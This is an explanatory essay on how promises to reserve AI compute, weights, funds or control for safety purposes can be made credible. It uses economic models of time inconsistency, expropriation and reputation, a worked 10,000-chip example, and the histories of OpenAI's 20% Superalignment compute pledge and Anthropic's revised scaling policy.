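# Holding AI compute and other safety-critical assets in trust: how commitments not to seize them are made credible

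## What is held, who holds it and what the promise is

Compute, short for computing power, means the chips, data centres and contracted capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Governments and AI companies sometimes promise to reserve part of it for a safety purpose, such as research by people outside the company. They make similar promises about trained models, money and control of a company. All of these assets are safety-critical because whoever controls them affects how safely people develop and use AI.

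The promisor, the party that makes the promise, gives up free use of something valuable and may later want it back. It could then seize the asset, by taking it from whoever is looking after it, or redirect it, by leaving it in place and changing what people use it for. A promise becomes a credible commitment when others have reason to believe that the promisor will keep it. Most of the methods that might make a promise credible come from family property, house sales, lending and constitutional law. People developed them for assets such as land, cash and shares, which behave differently from compute.

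### Five kinds of asset

Chips and data centres are the easiest assets to picture. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most price figures are for two models from the American company Nvidia, the older H100 and the newer B200. Training a large AI system can take thousands of them, connected in one data centre with a large power supply. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) consider compute a better means of governing AI than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect facilities of this size, owners can deny people access, inspectors can count the chips, and very few companies make them. A government seizes a data centre by sending officials to take over the building, whereas a developer can redirect one without moving any hardware, by putting its own jobs at the front of the queue.

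Contracted capacity is a right to use chips that someone else owns. The *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*, issued in August 2026 by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, concerns contracts tied to the price of compute. It describes the commodity behind them as typically access to rented capacity on hardware the buyer does not own. Operators rent out this access for fixed periods, often several years. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* warns that today's buyers and sellers may not be around to honour their deals, so reserved capacity can disappear without anyone seizing it. A promisor that wants the capacity back can cancel the contract, take it over, or let it run and give the hours to its own product teams.

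Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Sharing a copy doesn't deprive the holder of theirs, which is why Sastry and colleagues count trained models among things that are inherently difficult to control. The promisor can seize the weights by copying a file, and the holder still has the original and may notice nothing. A cryptographic key, the secret string of digits that unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights, is easier to keep scarce. Someone who obtains both the encrypted file and the key has in practice seized the model. Someone who has legitimate access to the model for safety testing but uses it to run a commercial product has redirected the model.

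A promisor seizes a safety fund by moving the balance back into its general budget. It redirects the fund by leaving the balance alone but widening the list of things that grants may pay for.

Controlling shares carry enough votes to choose a company's directors or block its largest decisions. If its rules allow, a company can regain that control by buying the shares back or by issuing enough new ones that the old ones no longer decide a vote. Redirection is harder to see from outside because the same holder keeps the shares but begins to vote them for a different purpose.

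### Why compute is awkward to hold

A bank can keep a gold bar for thirty years with a vault, a guard and an entry in a ledger. The bar weighs the same at the end, and any other bar of equal weight and purity could replace it. Cash in a bank account needs no engineers to maintain it, though it loses some value to inflation.

Chips age far faster than most industrial equipment. According to an analysis reported by Fortune (2026), owners of steel mills and rail tracks spread their cost over 40 to 45 years, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of AI hardware over roughly five or six. According to the same analysis, the hardware's real economic life is much shorter. CITP Blog's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton University, puts it at one to three years because chips wear out and better ones arrive, though the post invites corrections. If that is right, the hardware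 behind a five-year promise could be obsolete well before the promise ends.

However, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* relays 2026 figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The firm is not neutral, because its data came from Ornn, a start-up building a market in compute, and Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that the firm's crypto arm led Ornn's $33 million seed round. If the figures are right, a shortage can hold up the rent on an old chip, but it does not make the chip any better at the most demanding work. So a promise of "these 10,000 chips" differs from a promise of "capacity equal to 10,000 current chips", which obliges somebody to buy replacements.

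Someone must also pay for electricity, cooling, network connections, repairs and technicians. The chips are of little use to a holder who cannot afford to run them. A promisor that keeps control of the running costs can therefore undo the arrangement without seizing the chips, by not paying the bills.

Nobody can save compute for later use, either. Oil and gold can be stored, but an hour that a chip sits idle is lost, as Yang points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a report on the planned futures contracts. Returning seized chips therefore does not undo a breach in the way that returning a stolen gold bar would. If a developer borrows reserved chips for three months, the researchers lose a quarter of a year's research capacity, and they recover it only if someone supplies extra chips later.

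Unlike ounces of gold, hours of compute are not interchangeable. Prices vary with the provider, the region and the form of the contract, and the CFTC provisionally doubts that compute is yet uniform or liquid enough to resemble the commodities that usually underlie futures. It also expects most of the proposed contracts to settle in cash, because delivering compute would be difficult. A safety promise therefore needs to specify the compute it covers. "Ten thousand chips" leaves open which chip model is meant, how fast the connections between the chips are, and whether the operator may interrupt a job.

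Compute can also be used by someone who does not possess it. A researcher in one country can run work on chips in another, and some policy proposals would make this the normal arrangement. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steering these buyers to remote cloud access, since a few large operators are easier to track than many small ones. Remote access lets outside researchers use a reserve without running a data centre. But it also lets the promisor use the reserve without being seen by guards at the site.

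A chip can also be made useless to its holder without being moved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, rates the simplest method as deployable today. The cloud provider suspends an account or restricts its allocation of chips, though this does not affect chips that users run on their own premises. Other proposals would build the control into the hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests chips that need a new cryptographic signature at intervals to keep operating, and that lock themselves if someone tampers with them. *The Closing Window* proposes that new chips work only if they prove their location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this kind of enforcement as largely theoretical and predicts that many states would refuse to let one party have the power to switch off everyone's chips. If chips that need signatures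 are built, whoever issues the signatures will have more physical control over a reserve than whoever controls access to the building.

### Roles and legal devices

Besides the promisor, an arrangement to protect an asset can involve a holder, a beneficiary and an enforcer. The holder has the asset under agreed terms, as a trustee, escrow agent, custodian or keeper of a key. The beneficiary is the person or group the arrangement is meant to serve, such as outside safety researchers. The enforcer is the person or office entitled to go to court if the holder breaks the terms. One party may fill two roles, but some combinations are weak, such as when the promisor is also the holder and so has to guard the asset against itself.

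In a trust, a trustee owns property and must use it for named beneficiaries or for a stated purpose. A grandfather might transfer savings to his daughter that she may spend only on her nephew's schooling. The account is in her name, but she may not buy a car with the money, and the nephew can enforce the terms. A purpose trust, such as one for "AI safety research", has no beneficiary to do this, so its terms have to give somebody else the power to enforce it.

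In escrow, a third party holds an asset and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. House buyers in many countries, for example, pay a deposit to an agent, who passes the money to the seller once the ownership papers are in order.

Collateral is an asset that the promisor forfeits if it breaks the promise. A pawnbroker lends against a watch and keeps the watch if the borrower does not repay. Lenders already accept AI chips as collateral. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius borrowed about $775 million in July 2026 against installed GPUs and its customers' contracted payments. But chips lose value as they age, and Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026) describes growing doubt among banks and investors about how long they will be worth enough to secure large loans.

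Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary law or company decision. A tennis club might set its fees by a simple majority of members but require three quarters of them to agree before it sells the courts.

### Ten thousand chips for five years

A hypothetical case makes these devices easier to compare. A developer promises to reserve 10,000 AI chips for independent safety research for five years, and the government backs the promise. The developer is the promisor and the researchers are the beneficiaries. Either the developer or the government might later want the chips for something else.

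A year has 8,760 hours, so the reserve supplies 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At $2.50 per chip-hour, they are worth about $219 million a year, or roughly $1.1 billion over five years at a constant price. The $2.50 is illustrative, and by late 2026 it was somewhat low for H100s. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November. Neither article names the index behind its figure, so both are rough checks. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports a lower price, $2.35, for one-year H100 contracts in March.

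| Basis for the price | Per chip-hour | 10,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figure | $2.50 | $219 million |
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $149 million |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $206 million |
| H100, completed rentals, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $240 million |
| H100, implied rental price, 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $258 million |
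| H100, Nebius list price from 1 October 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $394 million |
| B200, implied rental price, 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $9.52 | $834 million |

These prices measure different things, and the choice of chip matters more than the choice of index. The illustrative figure would be far too low for B200s, even at the lower reading of $5.86, which Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* takes from the data firm Silicon Data. According to the same article, an H100 rented for $8 an hour in early 2024 and for less than $2 in late 2025. The value of the reserve could therefore rise or fall severalfold over five years while the wording of the promise stayed the same. Drafters who want the terms to follow the market now have more price data to use, since S&P Global Energy has begun to publish daily American rental prices for four Nvidia models.

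Four questions apply to any mechanism that is supposed to keep those chips reserved:

- Who can physically take the asset? For compute this includes anyone who can reassign the chips remotely, switch them off or cut the power.
- Who can lawfully take it? An owner, a legislature and a court may each have a route, and a seizure can be perfectly legal.
- Who can object? An objection counts for most when it comes from someone who will learn of the breach in time and has the right to go to court.
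- What does a breach cost? The promisor might forfeit collateral, pay damages or lose the trust of people it needs later.

Suppose the developer only announces the reservation and keeps running the chips in its own data centre. Its engineers can reassign all 10,000 by changing the scheduling software. The developer owns the chips, so it is probably free to do this unless it has signed a binding contract. The researchers can complain in public, but nobody has standing to enforce the reservation. The developer would lose some reputation but regain the use of chips that rent for $219 million a year.

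## Why a promise not to seize is hard to keep

The developer that announced the 10,000-chip reserve may have meant to keep its word. Reserving the chips was a good plan at the time because the promise would attract researchers and win the government's support. A year later, the researchers have moved their work onto the chips and the government has given its support. The developer already has most of what the promise could bring it and would now earn more by using the chips for its own products. This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes to carry it out.

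### Why good intentions do not solve it

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) did much to establish the idea in economics. One of its examples is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody lived there, and its policy is not to build dams for anyone who does. But people can work out that once houses are there, the government will prefer paying for dams to letting the houses flood. So they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams.

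Patents raise the same difficulty. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it immediately, so a government that always chose the best policy for the moment would cancel the patent. Hardly anyone proposes this, because it is obvious that inventors would stop inventing.

The formal version has two periods. In the first, people make a decision, x1, such as whether to invest. In the second, the government chooses a policy, π2. By then x1 lies in the past, so the government simply picks the π2 with the best results from that point on. But people chose x1 with π2 in mind. A plan made in advance therefore has to include one more term:

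(effect of π2 on x1) × (effect of x1 on society's welfare)

A government that decides in the second period leaves this term out. Its choice matches the best advance plan only if the term is zero. That happens when people ignored future policy or when their decisions made no difference to anyone. In the chip example, x1 is the researchers' decision to build their work around the reserve, and π2 is the developer's later decision about what to run on it.

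Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" to break such a promise. Even a policymaker who weighs the entire future correctly can break it, because by then people have already made the decisions it was supposed to influence.

### Taxing capital after people have built it

A capital levy is a heavy tax on wealth that people have already accumulated. The usual model of the problem comes from Fischer's *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government* (1980). Chari's *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (1988) works through a simple version.

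In Chari's version, people first divide what they own between spending and saving. Later, after their savings have grown, they decide how much to work, and the government taxes savings and wages to pay for a fixed amount of public spending. Taxing wages does some damage because people work less in response.

Suppose savings grow by 25 percent. A government that can bind itself in advance sets the tax on savings at 20 percent. Someone who put away $100 then has $125, pays $25 and is left with $100. This person loses nothing by saving, and Chari assumes that people in this position save everything they can. The government raises the rest of its money by taxing wages.

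In this model, the government cares only about its citizens' welfare, but if it cannot bind itself, it chooses the tax after people have saved. By then a tax on savings can no longer discourage saving, and it reduces the amount that must be raised from wages, so the best rate is 100 percent. People foresee this and save nothing. The government must then raise all its revenue from wages, and everyone is worse off than under the 20 percent tax.

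The result depends on who moves last. Chari finds that if a new tax takes effect one period after the government chooses it, savers have time to react, so the government goes back to the low rate. He warns that this would change if capital built up from one period to the next. A notice period before anyone may redirect compute could help for the same reason, but much less if the researchers had already spent their contribution and could not withdraw it before the notice ran out.

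### The obsolescing bargain

Foreign investors face a similar problem, which the economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 as the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company builds a mine, it can bargain hard because the host country wants the investment and the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has sunk its money into the mine, the host can demand more. It may take the mine outright or use what Schnitzer's *Expropriation and Control Rights* (1996) calls "creeping expropriation", such as raising taxes step by step. Creeping expropriation resembles redirecting compute because in both cases the original owner still appears to be in possession.

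Seizures of foreign-owned firms were once common. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) reports that 76 less developed countries forced at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. But these firms accounted for only 4.4 percent of the value of foreign-owned firms in those countries, and the paper reports no major expropriations between 1978 and the time it was written. Most host countries could have seized far more than they did, so something restrained them.

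Thomas and Worrall's explanation is that hosts wanted more investment later. They model a host and an investor who deal with each other indefinitely and have no court to enforce their agreement. More investment gives the host more to take, so the investor begins with less than would be efficient. The contract also delays the host's share of the profits. As those payments come closer, the host has more to lose by breaking the agreement, and the investor can safely invest more.

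Companies have used similar tactics. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme, and later resumed it in six stages. A partner in a compute reserve could likewise contribute in yearly instalments, so that the developer would always lose future contributions if it seized the reserve.

Some dispute that the investor's position weakens over time. Thomas and Worrall cite research finding that local businesses in the Mexican car industry came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied on their behalf. A research partner might gain similar protection if the developer's engineers came to rely on the partner's tools.

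### A game in two stages

Economists solve problems like these backwards, starting with the last decision. In UC Davis' lecture slides *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, Jerry decides whether to get a job, and his parents then decide whether to pay for his education. Jerry expects them to pay whether or not he works, so he doesn't get the job.

The same analysis applies to the chip reserve. Suppose a partner, such as a group of foundations, considers joining the reserve for one year on behalf of the researchers. It would contribute $250 million at the start, in money, software and staff time that the developer can use regardless of what it later does with the chips. A year's access to the chips is worth $300 million to the partner. The developer would earn $219 million if it used the chips commercially. The $250 million and $300 million figures are invented for the example.

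| What happens | Partner's result | Developer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Partner stays out and developer uses the chips | $0 | $219 million |
| Partner contributes and developer keeps the promise | gain of $50 million | $250 million |
| Partner contributes and developer redirects the chips | loss of $250 million | $469 million |

The developer decides last. If the partner has contributed, the developer gets $250 million by keeping its promise and $469 million by breaking it, so it would break the promise. The partner can predict this, so it stays out rather than lose $250 million. The developer then gets $219 million and the partner gets nothing. If the partner had contributed and the developer had kept its promise, the developer would have gotten $31 million more and the partner $50 million more.

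The partner may stay out even if it thinks the developer is probably honest. It stands to gain $50 million or lose $250 million, so it needs to be more than 83 percent confident that the developer will keep the promise.

Now suppose the developer expects to lose $240 million if it redirects the chips. Redirecting leaves it with $229 million, which is less than the $250 million it gets by keeping its word. The partner can safely contribute, and the developer earns $31 million more than it would if nobody could punish it. Kydland and Prescott similarly argue that a majority of workers might choose constitutional limits on its own power to take capitalists' wealth, because the capitalists would then save more and wages would rise.

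### The condition for keeping the promise

The game leads to a condition that applies to any of the mechanisms for protecting an asset. The promisor keeps the promise at date t if

G(t) ≤ p × L + dV

G(t) is what the promisor would gain at date t by redirecting the asset. L is the penalty for a breach, and p is the chance that the promisor suffers it. dV is the value today of the future cooperation the promisor would lose. The condition assumes that the promisor compares expected gains and losses in money, which is a simplification, especially for a government.

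In the running example, suppose p is 0.8, L is $300 million and dV is zero. The expected penalty is then $240 million, which exceeds the $219 million that the chips would earn in a year, so the developer keeps the promise. If the value of compute doubles, the chips would earn $438 million, and the developer breaks the promise.

The promise would fail well before the value of a chip-hour doubled. An expected penalty of $240 million is enough only while a chip-hour is worth less than about $2.74, and completed H100 rentals had reached that price by mid-October 2026. A small fall in p, the probability that the penalty is imposed, would also break the promise. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the promise fails once p drops below 0.73.

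A p of 0.8 is also harder to achieve than it may sound. Somebody has to detect the breach, a court has to accept the case, and the winner has to collect the money. If the chances of these steps are 95, 90 and 94 percent, the chance that all three happen is about 80 percent.

One way to cope with changing prices is to tie the penalty to them. With p at 0.8, a penalty of 1.25 times the market value of the redirected hours would match the gain at any price. But if the price doubled, the developer would owe about $548 million, and the penalty is useful only if the developer can pay it. The market price can also understate G. A developer that can rent equivalent chips elsewhere gains no more than their rent by taking the reserved ones. In a shortage, there may be none to rent, and the reserved chips could be worth far more to it.

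The gain and the penalty have to cover the same period. If a single $300 million payment released the developer from the whole five-year promise, the developer would weigh an expected penalty of $240 million against chip use worth about $1.1 billion.

### Where the penalty comes from

A company usually faces a penalty for breaking a promise because a court will enforce its contract, but a government can change the law that the court applies. Thomas and Worrall cite a 1974 resolution of the United Nations General Assembly under which disputes over compensation for nationalised property go to the courts of the state that took it. International bodies also hear such cases, but Thomas and Worrall note that even a binding judgment cannot extract more than the state is willing to pay. So p may be low for a government even when L appears large.

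Penalties from other governments can also fail to deter seizures. In 1962 Sri Lanka nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of Texaco and two other American oil companies. The United States suspended aid the next year, under a law that required this when a government failed to honour its obligations to American investors. Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all the remaining petrol businesses. It had already lost the aid, so L in the condition had fallen to zero for every further breach. Sri Lanka would still have had something to lose if the penalty had grown with each breach.

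A promisor can also hand over something valuable in advance as collateral. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared this to the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which rulers gave up people they cared about to secure an agreement. He expected such arrangements to matter because people often cannot rely on courts to enforce complicated promises cheaply and well.

A small example illustrates the mathematics in Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A supplier spends $10 on equipment that is useful for only one customer. Making the product will then cost another $30. The customer doesn't yet know what the product will be worth to it, and any value between $0 and $100 is equally likely.

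If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even. The customer buys only half the time, and the supplier's $20 margin on those sales just covers the equipment. The customer also cancels whenever the product is worth less than $50 to it, which is wasteful if the product is worth more than the $30 it costs to make.

Suppose instead that the customer deposits $10, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels. The break-even price falls to $40. Buying costs the customer $40 and cancelling costs $10, so the customer now buys whenever the product is worth more than $30. The customer's average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50. The party that posts the hostage can therefore benefit from doing so, because the other side no longer charges for the risk of a broken promise.

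The result requires the supplier to value the deposit at the full $10. But a supplier that values the deposit may be tempted to invent a reason to keep it, which is one argument for having a neutral party hold it. Williamson adds that a hostage can help people judge whom to deal with. Models in which rival states use compute to signal their intentions extend this idea.

### How a promise that held comes to fail

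A promise can satisfy the condition when the promisor makes it and fail the condition later. One reason is that temptation grows as the asset becomes more valuable, even if everyone involved still values safety research as much as before. If a company's rival releases a better model, extra compute may decide whether the company catches up, and shareholders will ask why 10,000 chips are earning nothing.

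Governments are tempted to seize assets for their budgets and, in the case of compute, for military and intelligence uses that have no market price. Wealthy democracies face this temptation too. Thomas and Worrall point out that the United Kingdom changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, taking it from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982. Oil prices rose steeply over the same period.

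Long-term contracts sometimes plan for such changes. Williamson quotes a 32-year agreement to supply coal to the Nevada Power Company. Under it, a gap of more than 10 percent between the contract price and the market price counted as a hardship, and the parties had 60 days to agree on a remedy before going to arbitration. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, so a compute agreement with the same threshold might have needed renegotiating within months.

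A promise can also fail because the people in charge change. An election may bring in a government that opposed the promise from the start and would lose little politically by breaking it. Several large expropriations followed changes of regime, as in Cuba in 1959–60 and Chile in 1971–72. Kydland and Prescott observe that a change of administration alters people's expectations at once, so partners such as researchers might leave the reserve before a new government had seized any chips.

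A company's leadership can change too, when a board replaces the chief executive or a new investor gains control. But the company's contracts normally continue to bind it, and its new managers cannot pass a law to cancel them. The commitments most at risk are those the company never put into a contract, such as a public pledge or an internal budget.

In a true emergency, breaking the promise may be right. If a government needed the chips to contain a cyberattack on hospitals, many of the researchers would probably agree to give them up. But a government usually has both the power to requisition property and the authority to decide what counts as an emergency, so it can claim one when it is merely tempted to seize the chips. Kydland and Prescott suggest making policy rules slow to change except in emergencies, which leaves open who should decide that an emergency exists. An independent body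 or a carefully written escape clause might settle this, though each has weaknesses.

For a company, the comparable event is insolvency. The people who then control its assets may never have made the promise, and their job is to repay creditors. The threat of a penalty also loses most of its deterrent effect. If creditors recover only 20 cents on the dollar, a $300 million penalty with a p of 0.8 has an expected cost of $48 million. Future cooperation is worth little to a company that is about to close. A deposit or a trust can still help if the asset is legally out of the creditors' reach before the company fails.

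### When reputation is enough

Many people keep promises without courts or collateral because they want others to trust them again. Chari shows how the same motive could solve the capital levy problem. Suppose people save as long as the government has always kept the tax low, and stop saving forever if it breaks its word. The government can still collect a great deal by raising the tax without warning, but only once, so if it cares enough about the future, it keeps the tax low every year.

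The same reasoning gives a value for dV in the chip example. Each year of cooperation is worth $31 million more to the developer than using the chips itself. If the developer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today and the arrangement could continue indefinitely, future cooperation is worth $279 million. This exceeds the $219 million gain from redirecting the chips, so reputation alone is enough to deter it. If the developer values next year's dollar at only 80 cents, future cooperation is worth $124 million and reputation alone is not enough. Reputation is sufficient only when the developer values next year's dollar at more than about 88 cents.

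A five-year promise is harder to sustain. At the start, the four later years of cooperation are worth only about $96 million to the developer, even if it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. This estimate is generous because it assumes that cooperation would last all five years. In the last year the developer has no future cooperation to protect, so it redirects the chips. The partner foresees this and stays out that year. Then the developer has nothing to protect in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Chari notes that a little uncertainty can sustain cooperation over long periods. If there is even a small chance that the promisor would keep its word in the final period, it has a reason to build a good reputation before then. Five years may be too short for this to help much.

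Reputation also requires partners to notice breaches and react strongly to them. Breaches are hard to notice when a developer redirects chips inside its own data centre. In Chari's model, even a slightly higher tax has to destroy people's trust, because otherwise the government would raise the tax a little every year. But partners may not withdraw their trust after a breach. Thomas and Worrall point out that both sides could then gain by renegotiating, so a promisor may expect forgiveness. AI companies have also broken public pledges that reputation was supposed to protect.

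It also matters whether the price rise is temporary or permanent. If the value of compute doubles for one year and then returns to normal, the developer could gain $438 million by seizing the chips. But it would risk an expected penalty of $240 million and future cooperation worth $279 million, a total of $519 million, so it keeps the promise. If the doubling is permanent, using the chips itself would earn the developer $438 million every year, compared with the partner's $250 million contribution. The developer no longer wants to cooperate on the old terms, and dV drops to zero just when the temptation to seize is greatest.

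Reputation deters seizure even less when a promisor expects a large and lasting gain in power. Suppose the developer believes a year's use of the chips would give it a 5 percent chance of a lead worth $10 billion over its competitors. That adds an expected $500 million to the ordinary gain of $219 million, for a total of $719 million, which is more than the penalty and reputation can offset together.

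Such a gain would also weaken the restraints. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the investor's threat to leave deters seizure because the host needs the investor's money and skills. A developer with a commanding lead might not need outside researchers, and a government with a decisive military advantage could disregard a foreign court. Partners who expect this have reason to withdraw early, which makes cooperation less valuable even before anyone has gained power. If the relationship has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, the $279 million falls to about $132 million, and reputation alone no longer protects the chips.

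The promisor may be wrong about its prospects. If competitors catch up, a company that has broken its promises could be left without allies. A promisor that is unsure of its lead therefore still has some reason to keep its word. But its decision depends on what it expects, so an overconfident promisor may break its word for an advantage that never arrives. To restrain it, partners would need to make the chips hard to redirect from the start, or have the penalty enforced by someone it could not control even if it gained the advantage it expected.

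## What happened to compute pledges that nobody held

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised a fifth of its compute to this work, a pledge much like the one in the 10,000-chip example. OpenAI kept the chips and continued to decide every quarter who could use them. It disbanded the team less than a year after making the promise.

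### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI described the commitment twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the work of making superintelligent systems follow human intentions. Most people would take the first version to mean that the new team would get the compute, but the second promises it for work on the problem, to which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute.

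The words "secured to date" also limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI already owned or had under contract in July 2023. Public discussion soon left out this limit. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy.

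The team didn't know what the 20 percent figure meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, quotes a source who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating it. The source described three possible schedules: 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

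The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours a year (an invented figure) for the next four years. The last row of the table assumes that the company's total compute then doubled every year.

| Meaning of "20%" (million chip-hours) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the secured hours each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
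| 5% of the secured hours each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Little at first, most in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 20% of all compute, including new chips | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

Safety research would get fifteen times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Under the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year and still been on schedule.

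### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

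The team of about 25 published some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence inside the company to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. In both accounts, the team's compute depended on its standing with management.

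The sources for this account were anonymous, and nobody has published usage records that would show the actual share. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike partly confirmed the account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI's own contracts also partly explain the anonymity. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken any back and was changing the paperwork. Even so, the people best placed to notice a breach had a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes a penalty less likely.

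After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded them into its wider research arm rather than keep them apart. This had some merit, because Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones, and safety researchers may do such testing better alongside the people who build the models. But once the team was disbanded, it could no longer ask for the compute.

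OpenAI also closed another safety team. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two safety teams (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). The Piedmont Exedra names them as AGI Readiness and Superalignment. It dates both closures to the end of 2024, but Kahn had already reported the end of Superalignment that May.

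### What OpenAI later said it had promised

On 22 July 2024, two months after Kahn's report, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

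OpenAI told the lawmakers that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also said that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just those of a specific team. Altman repeated the commitment on social media the next day, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. He wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" but did not mention that the pledge was limited to compute secured by July 2023.

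OpenAI's claim and Kahn's report could both be true. The second sentence of the announcement supports the company's view that the compute was not for one team alone, although that is hard to tell from the first. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still deliver most of the compute at the end. This defence would be more convincing if OpenAI had given the team a schedule or published a running total. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping the promise.

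The wider wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", could also let a company count monitoring toward its pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate that new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute use. If a company applied such monitoring to everything it ran, work that took 100 chip-hours would take 120, and monitoring would use about 17 percent of the total. The company could then come close to a 20 percent target without giving any chips to researchers studying how to control future systems. Nothing suggests that OpenAI counts its monitoring this way, but a promise of "safety compute" would allow it unless the terms say which jobs count.

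### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that a developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. The obvious objection is that the pledge had to withstand pressure from competitors, since a promise to pause is easy to keep when no competitor is close behind.

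This was a promise about conduct, and no third party can hold a decision to pause. But like a compute pledge, it could be changed by the company that made it. Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it, just as OpenAI could change its own compute budget. Keeping the promise also meant giving up more as competitors improved, which is when a developer would be most tempted to use chips it had reserved.

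A promise like Anthropic's is easier to check than a pledge of compute. The company published its policy in numbered versions, so anyone could see the change, whereas a developer can redirect chips without telling anybody.

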